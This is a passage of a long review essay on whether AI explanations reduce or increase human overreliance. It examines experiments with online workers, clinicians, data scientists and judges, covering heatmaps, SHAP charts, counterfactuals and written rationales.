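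For AI, Ehsan and colleagues imagine a loan officer in South Asia whose system learned from North American data. The system rejects a wealthy farmer because his income doesn't come from the sources common in that data. Knowing where the data came from gives the officer a reason to override the rejection, which a score alone would not. *Sensible AI* (2022) gives a medical example in which a system predicts a diagnosis and prompts the doctor to look at similar cases that had different diagnoses. In the robot study, a seamful display could have shown the students that the numbers only ranked the available moves.

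No design can show every seam, however. Ehsan and Riedl want designers to reveal what helps understanding and conceal what distracts from it. *PatchLens* (2026), discussing earlier work on seamful design, calls concealment "as much a design act as revelation". The explanation provider still decides what users see. A lender could decide that the origin of its data is a distraction and hide it, leaving the loan officer no better off than before.

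At the third level, the organisation, Ehsan and Riedl propose training that teaches designers to anticipate pitfalls and users to notice when they have fallen into one. They would involve users in design from the start and have managers imagine the worst headline a product could produce. Training should also enable staff to resist incentives to pursue adoption whatever the consequences. This last aim seems optimistic, because a designer who recognises a bad incentive may still have no power to change it.

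### Whether the remedies work

Neither *The Who in XAI* nor Ehsan and Riedl's article tests these remedies. *Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct support for seamful explanations. It describes a design process carried out with 43 people who use AI. Participants tried to predict where a system's assumptions would fail in practice, identified the stage of development where each gap arose, and then decided how knowing about it could help users. *Explainable AI Reloaded* reports that the study found three benefits. But a design exercise can't establish that the resulting explanations reduce misplaced trust. That would require comparing people who receive them with people who don't.

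Ehsan and Riedl cite work suggesting that people who learn about dark patterns reflect more on their own behaviour and can avoid some harm. Such training may not work for pitfalls, because people can learn to look for a trick, but the numbers on Robot C were genuine. Ehsan and Riedl list the effect of training on pitfalls as a question for future research.

Researchers could fairly easily adapt the robot study to test one of the remedies. They could give some participants, chosen at random, a note saying that the numbers rank the moves without explaining them. Before each crossing, all participants would decide whether to send the robot or wait for another. If the note works, participants who receive it should be less willing than the others to send the robot on crossings where it is likely to fail, but no less willing where it is likely to succeed.

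## Decision aids that are sometimes wrong: do explanations raise overreliance?

Unlike the people who watched the three robots, people who use a decision aid have to act on what they see. The AI recommends an answer and they make the decision, so researchers can count how often they accept wrong advice. Some large experiments found that explanations didn't lower this count, or even made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes, though a bad reason ought to make people suspicious. Others found that explanations can reduce overreliance, in one case to zero. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how easily people could use the explanations to catch mistakes.

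### When people and the AI are equally good

Many early studies reported that people decide better when an AI explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time. They would have done better still by always following the AI, so the help may have improved their accuracy only by making them follow it more often.

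Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers, about 100 for each version of each task. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered multiple-choice logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). People who judged reviews earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy. The AI was right 84% of the time, so they could not earn the bonus by copying it.

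One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence number. The remaining groups also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For LSAT questions, they were short written arguments. The researchers found no program that could write reasonable arguments, so one of them condensed the arguments for correct answers from a test-preparation book and wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong answers.

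| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Accuracy of people alone, in pilot studies | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Effect of explaining the AI's answer when that answer was wrong | Accuracy fell | Accuracy rose by 5% | Accuracy fell |

When people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence number without an explanation, they and the AI together outperformed either alone in all three tasks. Researchers call this complementary performance. On beer reviews, for example, people who saw the recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people working alone in the main experiment. Those who also saw highlights were right 88% of the time, not significantly different from 89%. Adding explanations of any type did not significantly improve performance in any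 task.

These averages are a poor measure of overreliance, because the AI was wrong on only 8 of the 50 reviews. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Each review was either positive or negative, so any fall in accuracy on the AI's mistakes means an equal rise in agreement with those mistakes, which is overreliance.

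Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct. On book reviews, however, explanations helped people resist wrong advice. The researchers suggest that people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less. Participants' own reports fit this explanation, as 30% of those who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered LSAT questions. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. The significance tests in the article's main text also cover overall accuracy rather than accuracy on the AI's mistakes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that explanations didn't improve decisions than that they increased overreliance.

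The researchers also tried to remedy this by having the AI give reasons for its two most likely answers, instead of one, when it was unsure. People then agreed with it less often, as intended, but they didn't become significantly more accurate overall. A user who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

### Seeing inside the model

Bansal and colleagues produced some of their highlights with a post-hoc method, which might not have accurately shown what the AI did. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a simple formula.

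The formula used either two features of a flat (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw how much each feature added to the price, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. This worked tolerably for ordinary flats. The researchers then invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by $700,000. People who were shown the formula could see the $350,000 figure that caused this error.

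People who could see the model's formula nevertheless corrected its absurd output less than people who couldn't. This happened in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, and again in the second, in which 750 people saw prices a tenth as high. Those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, so a failure to understand it wasn't the cause. They had the most accurate mental model by the usual test, but it didn't help them notice when the output was absurd.

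The formula also did not help where the model was reliable. On ordinary flats, people would have made smaller errors by adopting the model's predictions than by adjusting them. But people who saw the two-feature model's formula followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model.

In the third experiment, about 1,000 people priced all the flats themselves before they saw the model. This time, seeing the formula did not make them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the flat's strange layout in the earlier experiments. They thought people who had already priced the flat had probably noticed the layout.

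They tested this idea on another 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that certain flats had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, without the warning, people who saw the formula corrected its mistakes less than those who didn't. With the warning, both groups corrected the mistakes more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

The result fits the idea that too much information distracted people. Another possibility is that the formula made the model seem more trustworthy, and the warning may have overcome that trust. Either way, telling users that a case is unusual seems more useful than showing them how the model works. But somebody has to identify the unusual cases. The researchers suggest training a second model to do this, though it would also make mistakes.

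### When checking is cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If so, these results may not mean that people are simply too lazy or too trusting to use explanations well.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose an AI is right with probability p and a correct answer earns the user an amount V. If she accepts the AI's answer unchecked, she earns p × V on average. If she checks it and always ends up with the right answer, she earns V but has to spend some effort. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if

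cost of checking < (1 − p) × V.

If the AI is right 80% of the time and a correct answer pays 50 cents, checking is worth at most 10 cents' worth of effort. Without an explanation, the only way to check may be to do the whole task. An explanation will then change her behaviour only if doing the task costs more than 10 cents' worth of effort and checking the explanation costs less. If the task is easier than that, she will catch the mistakes anyway. If the task and the explanation are both harder, she will accept the advice either way. (This leaves out the effort of finding the right answer once she has caught a mistake.)

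Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could catch every mistake by following the path.

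| Maze | Explanation | Overreliance compared with a suggestion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Small (10 × 10) | Highlighted path | No clear difference |
| Medium (25 × 25) | Highlighted path | No clear difference |
| Large (50 × 50) | Highlighted path | Lower |
| All three sizes | Path in words ("left, up, right…") | No clear difference |
| Large (50 × 50) | Highlighted path that turned blue after crossing a wall | Lower (0%) |

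The paths described in words contained the same information as the highlighted ones, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step. This suggests that both the content of the information and the effort of using it mattered. As expected, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for a correct answer than when they earned 1 cent.

The results for medium mazes are a problem for the theory. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that highlights would reduce overreliance in these mazes. When this didn't happen, they suggested that the mazes might not have been hard enough. Yet in their fifth experiment, people gave up more of their pay for highlights in medium mazes than in small ones. They apparently found the highlights useful without becoming measurably less likely to accept wrong suggestions. If researchers can judge only afterwards whether a task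 was hard enough, they can make almost any result fit the theory.

The 0% figure is less impressive than it looks. Only 15 people saw the blue paths, and each received about three wrong suggestions. More importantly, the blue colour marked the mistake. An AI that could detect where its path crossed a wall could correct its answer instead of highlighting the error. The highlighted paths were also unrealistically helpful, because the researchers gave every wrong answer a visibly impossible path. The experiments therefore show that overreliance isn't inevitable when an AI explains its answers, but they can't show how often real explanations make mistakes so easy to see.

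Vasconcelos and colleagues use their theory to reinterpret the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. They suggest that the reviews were easy enough to judge without help, while the LSAT arguments were too complicated to make checking easier. Participants' reports support the second point, since only 2% of those who worked on the LSAT questions said they used the explanations to check the AI.

The effort of checking can explain why an explanation fails to help, but not why it would make people accept more wrong answers. Trust might explain that, because an argument that makes the AI seem reliable raises the user's estimate of p and so lowers the benefit she expects from checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to minimize the role of trust in their maze tasks, for instance by telling people nothing about the AI's accuracy, so their results don't show how much a persuasive explanation would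 offset the advantage of an easy check.

### Whether the user can verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) make the stronger claim, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare such explanations to the solutions of certain mathematical puzzles, which take a very long time to find but little time to check.

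The same kind of explanation can pass this test in one task and fail it in another. In their first example, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence giving his birthplace in a trusted source, so the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. In their second example, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible, which a reader who looks only at the highlight will miss.

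The opening praise highlighted in the film review may be exactly what determined the AI's output, which would make the highlight faithful. Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. An explanation that the AI made up afterwards would still be useful if it led the reader to proof of the answer. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time where a system fails, and that developers may need such explanations to find faults.

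To support their claim, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the answer and by whether people and the AI together did better than either alone.

| | Did better together | Did better together, but perhaps not because of the explanations | Did not do better together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not allow verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

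The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, presumably knowing how each study had turned out. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, but their table records only yes or no, which leaves room for judgement. At least one of the five successes, a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, is doubtful. An earlier article by Bansal and colleagues, who included Fok and Weld, listed it among the studies where the AI would have done better alone.

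Even if the claim is right, it offers little hope for many of the tasks that XAI researchers study. No explanation can let anyone verify at a bail hearing whether the defendant will reoffend. An explanation might still expose a serious flaw, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But such flaws are rare, according to Fok and Weld, and the diagnosis may still be correct, so the doctor would have to examine the scan from scratch.

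Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of overreliance. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure of an answer, she would be foolish not to accept the AI's, yet the usual definition counts her acceptance as overreliance if the AI turns out to be wrong. They would instead judge her decision by whether she had reason to expect the AI to do better than she would. The objection is fair when the AI is far more accurate than the person, but it applies less to the experiments with reviews and mazes, where the AI was about as accurate as the people it advised and accepting all its answers was not a particularly good strategy.

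### Making people think first

Designers can also make answers harder to accept without thinking, rather than easier to check. One way is to add a short delay, as Ehsan and colleagues suggested after the robot study. Researchers call this approach cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) found that such designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing people the AI's explanations.

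However, the designs also made people accept less of the AI's correct advice, according to the summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Part of the effect may therefore have come from a general reluctance to accept advice rather than a better ability to tell good advice from bad.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chose the design its customers said they preferred could easily end up with the one that led to the worst decisions. It would also have a commercial reason not to investigate further.

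The people who benefited most scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how inclined someone is towards effortful thinking. Those who scored lower presumably needed more help, but gained less. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured the same trait in their large mazes and did not find that it changed the effect of highlighted paths. Easy checks may therefore help a wider range of people than forced thinking does, although the study's estimate was too imprecise to be sure.

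The third experiment with flats resembled cognitive forcing, since people had to commit to a price before they saw the model's. It suggests that thinking first can keep a visible formula from distracting people. But the experiment also used a shorter training phase and no longer asked people to guess the model's prediction, so the order of the steps may not be the only cause.

### More recent evidence

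Later studies mostly examine which explanations help, and when. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, describes earlier results as mixed. In one experiment it reviews, causal explanations helped people recognise when the AI was wrong. Misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text, and the two together could doubly mislead people. But when the visual and written explanations contradicted each other, people were more likely to question the AI. This fits the account that overreliance depends on how much effort checking takes, because a contradiction is an easily noticed sign of error.

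*Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the finding that written explanations supporting an AI's answer cause overreliance. It proposes using this effect by showing these explanations only when a user's trust is low, because she is then more likely to reject good advice. This is reasonable if her distrust is mistaken, but if she distrusts the AI because it has just made a mistake, a persuasive explanation could lead her to abandon a sound judgement.

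Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people with much more knowledge and motivation than the average online worker. Twenty-three experienced trivia players competed in teams, each assisted by two AI systems built on language models. In one part of the game, teams first agreed on their own answer, then saw each AI's answer, confidence and written explanation before giving a final answer.

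Overreliance was rare in these conditions. By the researchers' count, AI suggestions misled the teams in 1.7% of cases, while the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion. The 1.7% isn't comparable with overreliance in the other experiments, because it includes only cases where a team abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one, not every case where people accepted wrong advice. The players' expertise, or their having answered first, may also have contributed as much to the low rate as the explanations did.

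Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Fok and Weld would predict this, because players could check the clues against the question. However, every suggestion came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether players would have done better or worse without any. The AI builders also didn't write a common set of explanations for the researchers to vary, so the systems that cited clues may have differed in other ways.

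Players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question were better signs that the AI was right. When one of the two AI systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct alternative 64.5% of the time. Confidence numbers had helped people in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, but they were little help here. When players and AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's confidence was barely better than chance.

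In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue for replacing post-hoc explanations of opaque systems with verification. Qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify how well it performs. This differs from what Fok and Weld mean by verification. Expert testing could work even for predictions that nobody can check in advance, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because experts can compare past predictions with what happened. A judge would then know how often the system is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about the defendant in court.

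## Doctors, judges and data scientists using explanations at work

Apart from the trivia players, most people in these experiments were online workers with no special training for their tasks. Defenders of explanations often argue that professionals would use them better because they know which reasons make sense in their field. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration relies on this idea in its guidance. The agency calls on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it.

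### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this defence in an experiment that the medical journal JAMA published in 2023. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

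Clinicians assessed two of the cases without AI predictions, which set a baseline, and were correct about 73% of the time (HealthDay, 2023). In other cases, they also saw a model's prediction. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanation was a heatmap that coloured the parts of the X-ray the model had based its prediction on.

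Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for such models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points rounded to one decimal place.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
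|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps undid only about a fifth of the harm from the biased models, an improvement of 2.3 points that was not significant, according to Healthcare Dive. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps as a safeguard. It is not evidence that explanations increase overreliance among clinicians, because the heatmaps didn't make the harm worse.

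Jabbour thinks clinicians have trouble because they must understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model. A heatmap marks an area of an image but doesn't show why that area mattered to the prediction. If it highlights a rib, the model may have used the density of the bone or something in the lung behind it. To discover the bias, a clinician would have to guess that the model was using bone density as a sign of age and age as a sign of pneumonia, and expertise in pneumonia helps only with the link between age and pneumonia.

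The researchers planted these biases, but similar ones can arise by accident. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives the example of data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model could learn from these data that being female lowers the risk. The harm in practice could be smaller than 11 points, because such a bias may be milder than the planted ones and clinicians in a real hospital can examine the patient. But a milder bias could also be harder to notice.

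### Family doctors and written reasons

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, reported a more encouraging result for 153 primary care doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The doctors diagnosed skin diseases from 12 photographs, with and without help from an AI model that was right about 79% of the time. All saw the model's prediction and a confidence number. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation: a heatmap, photographs of similar cases, or a written rationale from GPT-4V, an early language model that could process images.

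The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and 33% with it. The improvement was largest for doctors who saw no explanation and smallest for those who read the written rationales, though the difference between these groups was not significant. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted wrong advice, unlike the 623 members of the public who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The written rationales raised the public's accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Predictions without an explanation raised it by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6 points, respectively.

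However, the doctors' accuracy could barely fall, because they were wrong about nine times in ten without AI. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. The public's accuracy started at 69.7%, so it could fall much further.

The researchers tried to allow for the difference in difficulty by giving the doctors' task to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", defined as answering correctly only when the AI was also correct. This measure has a similar flaw, because a doctor who ignored the AI could still count as deferential. The AI was usually wrong on two or three of a doctor's cases, and a doctor who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time would get all of those cases wrong roughly 70 to 80% of the time. More of the students may have counted as deferential partly because they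 knew less about skin diseases.

The same flaw affects another of the study's conclusions. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it. This may be true, and the study did find that deferential doctors had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. But doctors who know less are more likely to meet the definition of deferential even if they never defer to the AI.

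The written rationales did have one benefit that doesn't depend on this measure, which is that doctors who read them had a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This held even when the AI was wrong, whereas the other explanations made the match between confidence and accuracy worse. The benefit could matter in practice, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can send the patient to a specialist.

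Half the doctors saw the AI's advice before they made their own diagnosis. Among doctors who read written rationales, the share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The recommendation is sensible, but the doctors were split among eight combinations of explanation and order, with only about 19 in each, so the gap amounts to about four people.

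### Data scientists and planted mistakes

Data scientists know more about models than clinicians do, so they might be better at using an explanation to find a fault. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability*, using a model that predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. They planted problems like those practitioners had described in interviews. Eleven employees of a large technology company then each explored the data and the model with one of two standard tools.

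Six of them used InterpretML to draw a generalised additive model (GAM), which calculates a separate score for each feature, such as age, and adds up the scores. The charts are faithful because they show the model itself. The other five used SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

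Suppose, for example, that a model gives the average person a 24% chance of a high income but gives one woman a 44% chance, purely because of her education, and that the data record her education in two columns. Whichever column SHAP adds first gets all 20 points of credit, and the other gets none. SHAP averages over both orders, so each column ends up with 10 points. Someone who looks at the chart will see two moderately important features instead of one very important one.

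The researchers planted this problem and five others, and asked a question about each. They gave participants credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for wanting more tests.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the age of 10% of high earners with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Old data | Asked whether a model built on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
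| Duplicate categories | Split one employer into "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into arbitrary bands (0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+) | 3 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | Asked how to improve the model on the basis of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Most participants noticed two of the problems, but they hardly needed the charts to do so. Anyone might doubt that data from 1994 still apply, or that 20 errors are enough to support a conclusion. On the other four problems, participants noticed something wrong in only 11 of 44 chances, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

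Some participants used the charts to explain away the problems. The missing values had created a spike in predicted income at exactly age 38. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran extra tests on the data and took their agreement with SHAP about age as confirmation. The tests and the chart were bound to agree because both relied on the same faulty data.

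The tools' reputation also made some people less critical. One participant did not fully understand SHAP's scores but assumed they made sense because the tool was popular. Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". The researchers did not compare a famous tool with an unknown one, so we don't know how much reputation mattered. Two participants, by contrast, lost faith in the tools when the charts did not explain enough.

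Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important appeared the most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable. But they were no less confident in the explanations, no more likely to mention a suspicion about the data or the model, and rated the model about as ready for use. Across all the groups, roughly two thirds rated it favourably for deployment.

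Although those surveyed had access to a tutorial, only 2% to 6% of them, depending on the type of chart, could accurately describe what the scores on the axis meant. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions. In the invented example, someone making this mistake would read the 10 points for education as a 10% chance of a high income.

People who used GAMs read the charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were wrong. People with more experience of machine learning also had less confidence in the model. The correlation was only −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence, although Kaur and colleagues call the relationship strong. One person with four years' experience saw no problems in the rearranged charts, while another with two months' experience was worried by the spike in age.

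Misplaced confidence can spread from data scientists to their colleagues. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, a 2020 interview study of practitioners, one interviewee said that teams further from a model's development, such as public relations, accepted its limitations more easily once explanations had won their trust. This is useful if the data scientist has understood the explanations, but if she hasn't, colleagues who trust the model because of them are unlikely to find out.

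### Judges and hypothetical defendants

The judges in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) misunderstood their explanations in a more basic way. The study concerned the Public Safety Assessment, which some American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It uses nine facts, including the defendant's age and criminal record, to score the risk of a new arrest and the risk of a missed court date, each from 1 to 6. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation, such as release with monthly phone calls or electronic monitoring.

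The researchers added counterfactual explanations. Formally, if a model f gives the output f(x) for a case x, a counterfactual is the most similar case x′ for which it gives some other chosen output:

minimise the distance between x and x′, subject to f(x′) = y′.

Here the researchers listed each single change to the defendant's record that would alter the recommendation. One box listed changes that would make it less restrictive, and another listed changes that would make it more restrictive. The lists were meant to show judges how easily the recommendation could change, whereas a refused borrower might use such a list to decide what to do next. If a defendant is 22 and the tool would recommend less restrictive conditions at 23, a judge who thinks that one year makes no difference has a reason to give the recommendation less weight.

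Eight judges from two states, with an average of 16 years on the bench, thought aloud as they decided fictional but realistic cases. All of them already used the tool. At first they mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. When a counterfactual added a pending charge, several wanted to know what the charge was. Others could not see how changes to a defendant's record had made the recommendation both stricter and milder, and one said they were "at an impasse".

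After the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges largely ignored the counterfactuals. One judge asked the question that became the study's title. After the first four interviews, the researchers gave the remaining judges a longer presentation with examples of how to use the explanations. Nearly all of these judges could then explain correctly what a counterfactual was. But when they considered actual cases, they still mistook the hypothetical changes for facts, and once corrected, they again did not change their decisions.

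One judge was a partial exception. If a single change moved the recommendation by several steps, this judge would ask why the tool was so sensitive. The judge might also use a counterfactual to decide which parts of a defendant's past to ask about at a hearing. This is close to what the researchers had hoped for. But the judge also said a large jump would raise the concern that the original recommendation was too lenient, so the explanation could have led to a harsher decision. Another judge became "more firmly convinced" of a decision after learning that the changes were hypothetical, although they contained no new information about the defendant.

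These judges may have lost little by ignoring the counterfactuals. Several said they relied mainly on the charge and the defendant's record and paid little attention to the risk scores. But some of the same judges described deferring to the recommendation, for example when the score was very high or very low. Another believed the training had asked judges to defer, although one of the researchers had attended it and recalled that judges kept full discretion. When judges do follow the tool, they have reason to care how easily its recommendation would change.

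The initial misreading is more dangerous. As Yacoby and colleagues point out, a judge who detained someone because of a hypothetical conviction would probably violate that person's right to due process. All eight judges in the study misread the counterfactuals at first, but with so few judges and only one way of displaying the counterfactuals, the study can't show how common the mistake would be. A clearer display might prevent it.

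### Reading the explanation as evidence about the case

The judges and many of the data scientists mistook explanations of a model for information about the people in the data. The judges looked for facts about the defendant, while the data scientists looked for reasons why people with certain characteristics might earn more. One data scientist reasoned that widowed people were likely to earn more because they inherit assets, although an inheritance isn't earnings.

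The clinicians in Jabbour's study may have done the same with the heatmaps, looking for disease in the coloured area instead of asking why the model had used it. The accuracy figures can't confirm this, because they don't show what the clinicians were thinking.

Professional training may even encourage the mistake. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that this happened to the judges, who learn in law school to ask whether an injury would have occurred if the defendant had acted differently. A counterfactual about the defendant's age or old convictions looks similar, but it explains the tool's output rather than the effect of someone's actions. Experts also have more knowledge to draw on when inventing a reason why an odd result might be right.

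### Where experts did benefit

If this account is correct, explanations should work better when they give reasons that professionals can check against the case. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. In the study, 76 dermatologists made skin cancer diagnoses with an AI's predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. They were significantly more accurate with the explanations (p = 0.013), and the improvement was unrelated to their experience.

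Dermatologists can check a mole for the irregular border that an explanation mentions. But higher average accuracy could mean that they caught more of the AI's mistakes or only that they accepted more of its advice. An earlier study of a similar system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations also increased dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses.

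Other medical evidence is less favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. Only eight studies in the review, or 15.7% of those assessed, were rated at low risk of bias, and the most rigorous of these tested non-experts.

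Explanations may be more useful to people who examine a model before anyone relies on it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, a 2024 review, describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of hospital records. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. The pattern was real, but the model could have made badly wrong predictions at a hospital where priests visited more or fewer patients.

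Afroogh and colleagues want to replace post-hoc explanations as a way of winning users' trust, but they accept that the tools are useful for finding faults in a model. The data scientists in Kaur's study tried to use them that way and mostly failed. Their results suggest that an audit needs people who can read the charts and who understand where the data came from, such as an intensive care nurse who would know why the priest had come.

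## Image question answering: explanations that made a system seem more capable

Most people never audit the AI systems they use, so they judge what a system can do from its answers and whatever it adds to them. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether written explanations help people judge this correctly. They made several AI systems unable to see colour and asked people to rate what the systems could do.

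The systems answered questions about pictures, a task called visual question answering, and added a sentence justifying each answer. For example, one system answered that a photograph showed summer "because the grass is green and the trees are casting shadows". People can easily do this task themselves, so they can judge the answers without knowing how the system works.

### Comparing what users believe with what is true

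Even developers often can't say exactly what a complex system can do. So if we test users' mental models in the obvious way, by asking them what the system can do, there may be nothing reliable to compare their answers with.

Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, proposed to avoid this problem with a mock medical AI that follows rules the researchers have written, including deliberate faults. Users would watch it diagnose patients and then choose from a list the if-then rules they think it follows. Suppose it takes the time of day into account, because meals affect blood sugar. A user may not know the time matters, may think something irrelevant matters, or may connect the right facts in the wrong way. Asking users only to predict the output would not show which of these mistakes they had made. Schrills and Franke reported no results.

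Sieker and colleagues used real models, so they didn't know all the rules the models followed, but they could control one important aspect of the models' input.

### Systems that could not see colour

The researchers used three models trained on colour pictures. For half of the test items, they gave the models a greyscale version of the picture, as if a camera had broken. Participants always saw the picture in colour and did not know about the change.

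Half of the pictures were photographs of everyday scenes, and the rest were computer-generated scenes of simple objects, such as metal cylinders and rubber cubes. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly when the picture was in colour and wrongly when it was in greyscale, so they could attribute the wrong answers to the missing colour.

The researchers recruited 160 participants online, all native English speakers with normal colour vision. Half saw each picture with the question and the system's answer, and the other half also saw the explanation. Each person judged 32 answers, marking each one as correct or incorrect and then rating how strongly they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that the AI recognised colours, shapes and materials, understood the scene, and was competent overall.

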